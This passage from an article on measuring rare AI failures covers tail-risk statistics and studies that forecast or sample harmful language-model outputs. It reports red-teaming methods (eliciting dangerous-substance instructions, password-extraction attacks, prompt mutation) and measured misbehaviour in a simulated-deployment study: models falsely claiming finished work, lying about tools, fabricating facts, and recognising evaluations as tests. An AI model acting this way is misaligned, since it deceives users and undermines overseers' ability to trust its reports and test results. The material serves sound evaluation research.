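Evaluators can also report expected shortfall at several levels. For Model A, the values are 1.10, 1.49 and 5.9 for the worst 5%, 1% and 0.1% of cases. Normally distributed errors with the same RMSE would give about 2.6, 3.2 and 4.0. Model A looks much safer than a system with such errors at the first two levels, and only the third shows that its worst errors are larger. Model B's value is 1.15 at all three levels.

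The RMSE does put a ceiling on expected shortfall. The average of the $k$ largest errors cannot exceed their root-mean-square, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed $n\times\text{RMSE}^2$, so

$$\text{ES}_q\le\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sqrt q}.$$

For the worst 1% of Model A's cases, the ceiling is 11.2 and the actual value is 1.49. An evaluator who has the individual errors should calculate the exact value, but a reader who has only a published RMSE can still use the ceiling.

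Expected shortfall adds little when the score is only pass or fail. If an agent fails in 1% of tasks, the average over its worst 5% is 0.2, which is the failure rate divided by 0.05. An agent that fails in 10% of tasks and one that fails in 40% both have an expected shortfall of 1.

### Coherence

The preference for expected shortfall over quantiles comes mainly from finance. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four coherent. Let $X$ and $Y$ be uncertain losses and $\rho$ the measure. In terms of losses, the properties are:

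- monotonicity: if $X$ is never larger than $Y$, then $\rho(X)\le\rho(Y)$
- subadditivity: $\rho(X+Y)\le\rho(X)+\rho(Y)$
- positive homogeneity: multiplying every loss by a positive number $h$ multiplies the risk by $h$
- translation invariance: adding a certain loss $a$ to every outcome adds $a$ to the risk.

Quantiles violate subadditivity, the property that the risk of two things together is at most the sum of their separate risks. People usually expect this from diversification. If a risk measure is subadditive, a bank can add up the risks of its branches and know that the total doesn't understate the risk of the whole bank.

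Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori give an example with two bonds. Each normally pays 100, but has a 3% chance of paying 70 and a 2% chance of paying 90. The bonds never default together. Each costs its average payment, 98.9.

In the worst 5% of cases, a single bond pays either 70 or 90. The smaller loss is 8.9, which is the value at risk. The average payment in those cases is 78, so the expected shortfall is 20.9. An investor who holds both bonds has paid 197.8 and has a 6% chance of receiving only 170, so the loss is 27.8 in all of the worst 5% of cases.

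| | One bond | Two bonds, risks added up | Both bonds held together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk, worst 5% | 8.9 | 17.8 | 27.8 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | 20.9 | 41.8 | 27.8 |

The value at risk of holding both bonds is greater than the sum of the two bonds' separate values at risk. Acerbi and colleagues note that an investor who minimised value at risk would put all the money in one bond. Expected shortfall correctly shows that diversification reduces the risk.

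The same thing can happen in software. A product might have 100 components, each of which fails independently in 0.6% of runs. If a failure counts as a loss of 1 and a success as 0, the 99% quantile of loss is zero for every component. A team that checked only each component's quantile would find no risk, yet 45% of runs have at least one failure. The expected shortfall over the worst 1% of runs is 0.6 for each component. These add up to 60, which overstates the expected shortfall of the whole product, but subadditivity ensures that the sum is never an underestimate.

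This guarantee holds when expected shortfall is the average of exactly the worst share of errors, such as the worst 1%. Averaging every error at or beyond the quantile can include many more errors when some are tied. For Model A at the 1% level, the quantile is 1 and all 10,000 errors are at least 1, so that method gives 1.005, which is the MAE, instead of 1.49. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) show in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that averaging exactly the worst share is always coherent, while averaging everything at or beyond the quantile may not be when outcomes tie. Ties are rare among measured temperatures but common in tests that award whole points.

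Acerbi and Tasche also show that expected shortfall changes gradually as the level changes. A quantile can jump, as Model A's does from 1 at the 99.99% level to 50 at any higher level, so two evaluators who chose nearly the same level could report very different results.

Acerbi and Tasche refuse to call value at risk a measure of risk because it doesn't satisfy all the axioms of coherence. Coherence seems less decisive for AI evaluation. The MAE is coherent, since it is the expected shortfall over all cases, yet Model A scores better by a wider margin on MAE than on RMSE. RMSE, applied to the sizes of errors, satisfies every axiom except translation invariance. Adding 10 to each of Model A's errors, for example, raises its RMSE by only 9.90. Translation invariance matters to a bank that has to hold money against its losses, but hardly to someone choosing between two weather models.

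Positive homogeneity is also doubtful for catastrophes. If a company can survive a loss of 50 but not 100, doubling the loss more than doubles the harm. An evaluator can account for this by converting errors to severity before calculating the expected shortfall, but the result then depends on the conversion.

### Calculating and minimising expected shortfall

For a finished test, calculating expected shortfall only requires sorting the errors and averaging the largest. Training a system to have a low expected shortfall is harder, because the set of worst cases changes whenever the system does. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that avoids identifying the worst cases in advance. For a sample of $n$ errors it is

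$$\text{ES}_q=\min_t\left\{t+\frac{1}{qn}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(|e_i|-t,\,0)\right\}.$$

The sum contains only the amounts by which errors exceed a trial value $t$. For the worst 1% of Model A's cases, $qn$ is 100, and different trial values give:

| Trial value $t$ | Sum of the excesses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,049 | 100.49 |
| 0.5 | 5,049 | 50.99 |
| 1 | 49 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 48 | 2.48 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 |

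The lowest result is 1.49, the same as before, and it occurs when $t$ is the 99% quantile. Raising $t$ slightly increases the first term and reduces the excess of every error above $t$ by the same amount. Because the total excess is divided by 100, the result falls only while more than 100 errors lie above $t$. If several values of $t$ give the same minimum, the quantile is the smallest of them.

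The expression in the brackets is convex in $t$, so any minimum an algorithm finds is the true one. It is also convex in $t$ and the decision together if the loss is a convex function of the decision, as it is for a portfolio of assets. Rockafellar and Uryasev could therefore minimise expected shortfall by linear programming, a standard and fast method. Losses in neural networks are generally not convex, so developers who train with the formula have no guarantee of finding the true minimum, though they can still adjust $t$ along with the network's parameters. Only errors above $t$ affect the sum, and if the training data contain no disasters, minimising the sum cannot train the system to avoid them.

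Rockafellar and Uryasev also proved that if losses are normally distributed and the investor's required return is a binding constraint, the same portfolio has the lowest variance, value at risk and expected shortfall. Similarly, for normal errors centred on zero, the 99% quantile is always 2.58 times the RMSE and the expected shortfall over the worst 1% is 2.89 times the RMSE, so all three measures rank systems identically. Tail measures can rank systems differently from RMSE only when the systems' error distributions have different shapes.

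### Ranking language models by expected shortfall

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) ranked 11 language models, released in 2024 and 2025, by expected shortfall on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Each model responded once to each prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 judged the responses without being told which model had written them. The first two judges were also among the models tested.

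The judges rated each response for bias, unfair treatment of groups, ethical problems and epistemic unreliability, which covers unsound or misleading claims. Abhishek and colleagues converted the ratings to a score between 0 and 1 for each kind of harm, partly by taking root-mean-squares. They then combined the judges' scores with a formula that emphasises the most severe one. If two judges give 0 and the third gives 0.9, the combined score is 0.68, whereas the ordinary average is 0.3.

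With $h_1$ to $h_4$ as the combined scores for the four kinds of harm, the total for a response is

$$L=-\sum_{j=1}^{4}\log(1-h_j+0.000001).$$

Abhishek and colleagues then calculated the average of $L$ over all prompts and its expected shortfall over the worst 5%, which is about 45 prompts. Seven of the 11 models show the pattern:

| Model | Average | Expected shortfall, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
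| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 |

The rankings of all 11 models by average and by expected shortfall differ only in second and third place. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is second by average and third by expected shortfall, and Gemini 1.5 Pro is the reverse. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap on both measures, so the swap could be due to chance.

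This is much weaker evidence for tail measures than Abhishek and colleagues suggest. They write that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. In their results, however, whenever two models' expected shortfalls differ twofold, their averages differ by a factor of at least 2.8. They also give gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat as an example where the choice of measure changes the decision, but these models rank seventh and eighth on both measures. Expected shortfall covers a wider range than the average in absolute terms, but its highest value is only five times its lowest, compared with almost 14 times for the average.

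Other choices affected the ranking at least as much. Calculating the expected shortfall over the worst 10% or 2.5% instead of the worst 5% also reversed one pair of models. Leaving out Claude or Gemini as a judge reversed three pairs, while leaving out GPT-5.1 reversed none.

The agreement between the rankings is not very surprising, because the researchers chose prompts that tend to provoke harmful answers. Harm was therefore common enough to affect the average, as it was in the glucose benchmark. With 901 responses per model, no measure can provide much information about failures that happen once in 10,000 responses.

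The scale for $L$ is also a problem, because a few responses with the highest possible score could have a large effect on a model's expected shortfall. A score of 0.9 for one kind of harm adds 2.3 to $L$, a score of 0.99 adds 4.6, and a score of 1 adds 13.8. The last figure depends entirely on the 0.000001 in the formula, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If that constant were 0.001, the figure would be 6.9. When Abhishek and colleagues used a measure of harm that cannot exceed 1, the highest expected shortfall was 2.3 times the lowest instead of five times.

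Abhishek and colleagues describe the weights behind the scores as value judgements that others could reasonably change, and say that the scores are not probabilities of real harm. Models can also get a low score by refusing to answer. The prompts are mainly in English and from a Western perspective. Differences between prompts explained 26% of the variation in scores, compared with 14% for differences between models.

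Abhishek and colleagues' suggestion for using the results is more convincing than the ranking. A buyer sets a limit on expected shortfall, rejects every model above it, and then chooses among the rest on other grounds. With a limit of 4, five of the 11 models would pass. If the upper end of the 95% confidence interval also had to be below 4, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro would pass. The method doesn't require a reliable order among models with similar scores, which the data often can't provide. In this study, 44 of the 55 pairs of models could be separated with 95% confidence.

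### When the worst case is a wrong label

A measure that depends on a few extreme cases is reliable only if those cases are recorded correctly. Suppose someone mistypes one true value in Model B's test, so that one of its errors appears to be 50. B, the safer model, then looks more dangerous than A. Its maximum error rises from 1.15 to 50, the same as A's. Its expected shortfall over the worst 1% rises to 1.64 and its RMSE to 1.25, both worse than A's.

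*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) examined 26 popular language-model benchmarks and identified 57 ways they can lead users to wrong or unsupported conclusions. These include incorrect answers, poor coverage and results that people misunderstand. In materials science, the "true" values are themselves calculations, and Morrow and colleagues caution that the quality of these calculations depends on the method and its numerical settings.

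One solution from robust statistics is to use measures that a few bad values cannot distort. A measure's breakdown point is the share of the data that can be arbitrarily wrong before the result becomes arbitrarily wrong too. The median has a breakdown point of 50%, and an average that leaves out the largest and smallest 1% of values has a breakdown point of 1%. The RMSE, expected shortfall and maximum error have a breakdown point of zero, because a single sufficiently wrong value can make any of them arbitrarily large.

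Robust statistics limit the effect of a single large error whether it comes from a mistyped label or a patient's death, so they can hide a real disaster. Morrow and colleagues therefore advise against using them on their own and recommend a violin plot, which shows the whole distribution of errors. This works well for their example, a model that fails in 10% of cases, but a failure in one case out of 10,000 would be a barely visible line.

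The exceedance rate is a reasonable compromise. A single wrong label or real disaster changes it by at most $1/n$, however extreme the value. Somebody still has to look at the case to determine which of the two it is.

Inspecting large errors by hand usually takes little time because there are so few of them. Suppose a model fails badly in 1 case out of 10,000, and 1 label in 1,000 is badly wrong. A test of 10,000 cases would then contain about 11 large errors, ten of them labelling mistakes. Someone who assumes that all 11 are labelling mistakes will be right about ten of them but miss the one catastrophic failure, which checking each case would reveal. As models improve, labelling mistakes will make up a growing share of the large errors, which will make it more tempting to dismiss them all.

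Inspection can show that an outlier is real or that it is spurious. The unexpected molecular states that Olsson and colleagues discuss turned out to be real, but the defect that Kang and colleagues' potential predicted in silver gallium selenide did not. A rule that discounts outliers would have treated both the same way.

Checking the labels only for large errors biases the result in the system's favour, because correcting one of those labels usually lowers the error. A wrong label can also hide a catastrophic error. If the true glucose level is 60 but the label says 100, a prediction of 100 has a measured error of zero and nobody will look at it. Evaluators can estimate how common this is by also checking a random sample of the cases with small errors. They should set the rules for changing a label before they see which system would benefit, and ideally the person checking the label shouldn't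 know what the system predicted.

When the check shows that a label was wrong, the evaluator should correct it and recalculate the error, since deleting the case would also remove any real error the system made on it. Some cases will remain unresolved, for instance because nobody can repeat a blood test from last year. The evaluator can publish the maximum error with and without these cases. If A's worst case were one of them, the maximum would be 50 with it and 1 without it, and a cautious user would plan for 50.

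## How many tests a rare failure requires

Careful labels and a good tail measure help only with failures that occurred during the test. In the 37% of 10,000-case tests that contain none of Model A's random failures, the RMSE, expected shortfall and maximum error are all 1, so A looks better than B on all three. No measure calculated from those errors can reveal the missing failure, but an evaluator can still work out how common failures might be despite the clean result.

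### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each case, independently of the other cases. The chance of no failure in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. A test of 10,000 cases with no failures rules out failure rates above about 1 in 3,300, with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above one in a million takes three million cases with no failures. At that rate, a system that answers a billion queries a day could fail 1,000 times a day.

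Each failure in the test raises the limit.

| Failures in the test | 95% upper limit on the rate | Cases needed to rule out rates above 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.0/n$ | 30,000 |
| 1 | $4.7/n$ | 47,000 |
| 2 | $6.3/n$ | 63,000 |
| 10 | $17.0/n$ | 170,000 |

An evaluator who sees one failure in 10,000 cases may also want a lower limit on the failure rate. The usual 95% interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side, runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, so its upper end is 220 times its lower end. Ten failures in 100,000 cases give the same observed rate but a narrower interval, from about 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 5,400.

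If a study for the FDA contains 10,000 independent pairs of glucose readings and no reversed ones, the true rate of reversals could still be 1 in 3,300. At that rate, a monitor that takes a reading every five minutes would produce a reversed one about every 12 days.

Independence is often the weakest assumption. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of 26 airline tasks five times, for 130 runs in total. If an agent did nothing disastrous in any of them, the upper limit on the rate of such failures would be 2.3%, assuming the runs were independent. But if the agent always behaves the same way on the same task, the repeats add no information, and the limit rises to 10.9%, based on 26 tasks. Both figures also assume that the tasks the agent meets in actual use resemble those 26.

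### How few cases a tail measure uses

In a test of 10,000 cases, the expected shortfall over the worst 0.1% is the average of the ten largest errors. If Model A's failures occur at random, this average depends almost entirely on how many failures the test contains.

| Failures in the test | Chance | Expected shortfall, worst 0.1% | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 37% | 5.9 | 1.12 |
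| 2 | 18% | 10.8 | 1.22 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 15.7 or more | 1.32 or more |

The long-run value is 5.9. Estimating it with a standard error of 10% would take about 700,000 cases. Abhishek and colleagues used 901 prompts, so the worst 0.1% of each model's responses is less than one response.

Expected shortfall is worth reporting because it responds much more strongly than RMSE when a failure appears in the test, but it needs at least as many cases. For failures that happen once in ten million uses, a direct test would need 30 million cases without a failure, and a person or program would have to grade them all. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn about failures from near misses, or to make failures more common during a test and then correct for the higher rate.

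### Extrapolating from near misses

Language models usually generate responses partly at random, so a prompt that gets a harmless answer 999 times may get a harmful one the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to learn more from each prompt than whether one response passed or failed. They estimate the prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts in the test:

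1. Convert each prompt's probability $p$ to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 prompts, about 1 prompt in 1,000 should reach the highest score, 2 in 1,000 the next, and so on.
3. Fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$.
4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

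The justification comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and the line is straight for one of these, the Gumbel. In terms of the original probabilities, $-\log p$ for the most dangerous prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose a test gives the values in the first two rows below. The exponent halves from 8 to 4, so the forecast keeps halving it.

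| Number of prompts | Highest probability of a harmful response | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-8}$ | measured |
| 1,000 | $10^{-4}$ | measured |
| 10,000 | $10^{-2}$, or 1% | forecast |
| 100,000 | $10^{-1}$, or 10% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-0.5}$, or 32% | forecast |

An evaluator who generated one response to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no harmful responses. The forecast is that a set of 100,000 prompts will include at least one that gets a harmful response about a tenth of the time.

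Risk can also add up across many prompts even if none is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful response, the chance of at least one such response is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk by combining the probabilities measured in the test with the extrapolated ones.

The main experiment in Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous substances, and it tested two Claude models and their base models. It used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts was to elicit the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. Overall, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted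 a log-normal curve to all the test prompts.

The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. Since 72% of them were off by at most one order of magnitude, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The average absolute error stayed below 0.02 because most of the probabilities were tiny, but that is of little use to a developer who has to decide whether a harmful response will occur once or 3,000 times.

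To save computing time, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, although a model could word the same information in many ways. They also sampled at least 100 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku in a smaller experiment. In 75% of cases there, the method correctly predicted whether any prompt's probability would exceed 50%. On multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, its average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method.

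None of these forecasts covered more than a thousandfold increase in scale, and the prompts in the test and the simulated deployment always came from the same source.

### When the forecast is too high or too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) derives the sources of the forecast's errors mathematically. One source makes the forecast too high on average. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the method treats the highest score as a 1 in 1,001 event. That score is sometimes much rarer, and its average rarity on the logarithmic scale used for the fit is about 1 in 1,800. The tenth-highest score is hardly affected, because its average rarity is 1 in 105 and the method assumes 1 in 100. The fitted line therefore tends to rise too steeply.

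The forecast is too low if scores in the tail rise faster with rarity than a straight line does, and too high if they level off.

The most worrying error occurs when a test contains no prompts of a rare kind that the model handles badly. Suppose 1 prompt in 5,000 is of this kind. A test of 500 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment with 100,000 prompts will contain about 20. A line fitted to the scores of ordinary prompts doesn't account for the rare ones, so the forecast can be far too low.

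*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, the ICML 2026 version of this work, describes over-prediction as typical and as the safer kind of error. But when Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven models on real prompts, the forecast was too low for all of them. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. In one example, which they chose because its error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050, an eightfold increase, was too low by a factor of about 60.

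Jones and colleagues may have had better results because they generated all the prompts for a given substance from the same instruction. This made a small sample likely to resemble a large one. Real users ask for many different things in many different ways.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast the highest risk scores in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. A model could become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous, so they use only the adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk score. When they left out this safeguard and used a fixed split, the squared error of the forecast fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%.

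The main language-model experiment was a game in which the model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were strong attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The new training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on held-out passwords. Training the model to leak less reduced the error less than sixfold, although both methods made the worst leak about $10^{40}$ times less likely. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the new training improved the forecast no more than ordinary training did (14-fold against 15-fold) until the researchers also calibrated the forecasts. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a version of the training that changes the model as little as possible reduced the squared error 3.2-fold.

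The leak probabilities cover only the first token of the reply, so Schwarzer and Niekum also sampled 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. The model leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards. By the rule of three, finding no leaks in 8,064 replies rules out leak rates above about 1 in 2,700, if the replies are independent. This is good evidence that the training worked, but the sample is too small to confirm reductions anywhere near as large as those calculated from the first token. The researchers also drew their new test prompts from the same kinds they had trained on, so the test would not detect leaks that occur only with other kinds of prompt.

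### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate the probability of a rare event. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, researchers use it to estimate how often a model gives a harmful response to a particular prompt. They generate $k$ responses, $x_1,\dots,x_k$, from a modified version of the model that fails more often. A judge assigns $h(x_i)=1$ to each harmful response and 0 to the others. The estimate is

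$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the original model gives response $x_i$ and $q(x_i)$ is the probability under the modified model. A response that the modified model gives 2,000 times as often as the original counts as 1/2,000 of a failure.

Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful response once in 10,000 attempts and the modified model gives it 20% of the time. Each harmful response from the modified model then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. Among 500 responses from the modified model, about 100 will be harmful. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's rate. The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Sampling the original model directly would require 1.25 million responses for the same precision.

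Real gains are smaller because the weights vary. Suppose the original model also gives a second harmful response once in 10,000 times, but the modified model gives it only once in 100,000. The original model's true failure rate is then 0.0002. In about 99.5% of tests with 500 responses, the second response will not appear, and the estimate will be near 0.0001. In the rest, it will appear with a weight of 10 and raise the estimate to about 0.02, which is 100 times the true rate. The average over many tests is correct, but nearly every test understates the risk. The modified model therefore has to fail in the same ways as the original, and the researchers choose its settings to keep the variance of the estimate low.

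They first showed that testing only one response per prompt can be misleading. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. For each request, they took the single response the model produces without randomness, then sampled 10,000 responses.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one response | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
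| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Importance sampling generally matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and it could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. The direct results are uncertain at low rates. For instance, ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with true rates from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540. Some importance-sampling estimates were far below one in a million, which is too low to check with 10,000 direct samples.

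A precise rate for one prompt is also a poor guide to the rates for other prompts. Harmless-looking changes of wording sometimes raised the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude, in one case from about one in a million to 19% for Phi-4. After estimating the rates for 30% of a set of reworded requests, the researchers did predict the worst case on new prompts well. But they split the set at random and each request had 25 versions, so nearly every request had versions on both sides of the split. This made the task easier than predicting the response to a new kind of request.

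The method requires access to the model's weights and a judge that can recognise harm. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a less safe version of a model, but they blend it with the original in different proportions. They measure the failure rate of blends that fail fairly often and extend the trend to the original. On Qwen 3 4B, this needed up to 30 times fewer responses than direct sampling and did better than importance sampling. However, they scored each method only on how well it separated prompts that led to at least one failure in 100,000 responses from prompts that led to none. Multiplying all of a method's estimates by ten would not have changed its score. The trend was roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale for this model, but they warn that it may not be for others.

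### Reaching severe behaviour in stages

The stage-by-stage method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* doesn't require access to a model's weights or a less safe version of it. One of its tests estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at medium reasoning effort, would generate at least 6,000 tokens in response to a random prompt:

1. The researchers sent the model 1,000 random prompts. The longest 10% of responses had at least 492 tokens.
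2. They kept those 100 prompts and made small random changes to them until they had 1,000 again. Whenever a change took the response below 492 tokens, they went back to the previous prompt. The longest 10% of the new responses had at least 1,022 tokens.
3. They repeated the process from those prompts, and the threshold rose to 2,243 tokens.
4. In the last set, about 23.3% of responses reached 6,000 tokens.

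Multiplying the shares gives the estimate:

$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.233=0.000233,$$

or about 1 in 4,300. The whole procedure took 3,700 responses. The same number of random prompts would have produced 0.86 such responses on average, so a direct test could easily have found none.

The researchers compared the method with direct sampling in four cases, running it five times in each. In all four, the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. The researchers don't claim to have validated the method for much rarer events. Because each changed prompt resembles the one it came from, 1,000 prompts in a later stage contain less information than 1,000 independent ones.

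This approach also depends on intermediate stages. Prompts that produce a response of 2,000 tokens can lead to prompts that produce one of 6,000. But if an agent either deletes a database or doesn't, there may be nothing to select for until the first deletion. An evaluator would need a graded warning sign, such as the probability that the agent assigns to the delete command, and that sign would have to rise before the deletion.

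The 1 in 4,300 rate also doesn't apply to ordinary users, because it comes from random prompts. Each prompt is a string of 40 tokens that the researchers generate using another model's vocabulary, and the safety filter of Claude's provider blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Using a different model's vocabulary changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B, the share of responses with at least 20,000 tokens was 54.5% with one vocabulary and 0.93% with another.

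### Replaying real conversations before release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method OpenAI tested for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave, based on prompts from real users. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next response. Another model then checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of responses with each kind is the forecast, with no extrapolation or reweighting.

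Researchers used conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4. They finalised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the results. Six of the 20 categories show how accuracy varied. The figures are cases per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have finished work it hadn't | 281 | 259 | 256 |
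| Lying about tools | 198 | 207 | 65 |
| Fabricating facts | 127 | 322 | 268 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |
| Extremist content | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that the odd use of the browser would nearly disappear, but that behavior tripled too, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

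Across several releases, the simulation predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 cases in which the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that caused trouble in the past, predicted it for 7. Overall, the simulation was only about as accurate as the much simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, and it did better in only 11 of the 20 categories. But it did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

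Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. The rule of three assumes that a system behaves the same way in the test as in use, which may be false if the system can tell them apart. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it identified 99 to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones.

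A realistic replay for a software agent has to include the files and services the agent would use, but an unreleased model must not be able to damage them. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the responses from those files and services. When that model was given the original conversation, a copy of the code and other records, a judge model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

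The number of conversations still limits how rare a failure the method can reliably find. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their search would find any kind with at least ten examples, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. Keeping the overall chance of missing any of them to 5% means that each kind can have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. For that, a kind must appear 20 times on average, so the search could reliably find only misbehaviour that occurs at least once in 35,000 conversations. A simulation of 200,000 conversations, about the number they had from GPT-5.2, could reliably find only misbehaviour that occurs at least once in 10,000.

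A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has a 7% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 700,000. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest oversampling conversations that are more likely to go wrong, then correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling.

Evaluators could need far fewer tests if they know where a failure can occur. Suppose an agent can delete a customer's database in only 1 conversation out of 1,000. If evaluators replay 30,000 of those conversations and see no deletion, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the deletion rate of 1 in 10,000 for that group, and 1 in 10 million for all conversations. Sampling from all conversations would take 30 million replays to establish the same limit. The limit for all conversations is invalid if the agent can also delete the database in a conversation that nobody classified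 as risky, or if a new model has abilities that users of the old one never tried to use.

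## Why scoring only the extreme cases can mislead: AI weather forecasts

Rare events are hard to test in many fields because there are too few failures to study, but weather forecasting largely avoids this problem. Any one place seldom breaks a temperature record, but a global forecast covers hundreds of thousands of places, so many records are broken every year. Researchers can therefore score a model on the extremes alone, so that an average over ordinary cases doesn't hide them. But four studies from 2026 that compared AI and physics-based models on record-breaking weather disagree about which kind forecasts it better, and much of the disagreement comes from how they scored the forecasts.

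### Record heat, cold and wind in 2020

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). HRES calculates the weather from the equations of atmospheric physics, while the AI models learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. For each land location outside Antarctica and each calendar month, the researchers found the highest temperature, the lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They counted any value beyond those limits as a record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

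Over all cases, GraphCast and FuXi had a lower temperature RMSE than HRES at most lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it predicts), but Pangu-Weather did not. All three had a lower wind RMSE than HRES at nearly all lead times. But HRES had the lowest RMSE for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest at short lead times and shrank beyond five days. The researchers found the same pattern in data from 2018.

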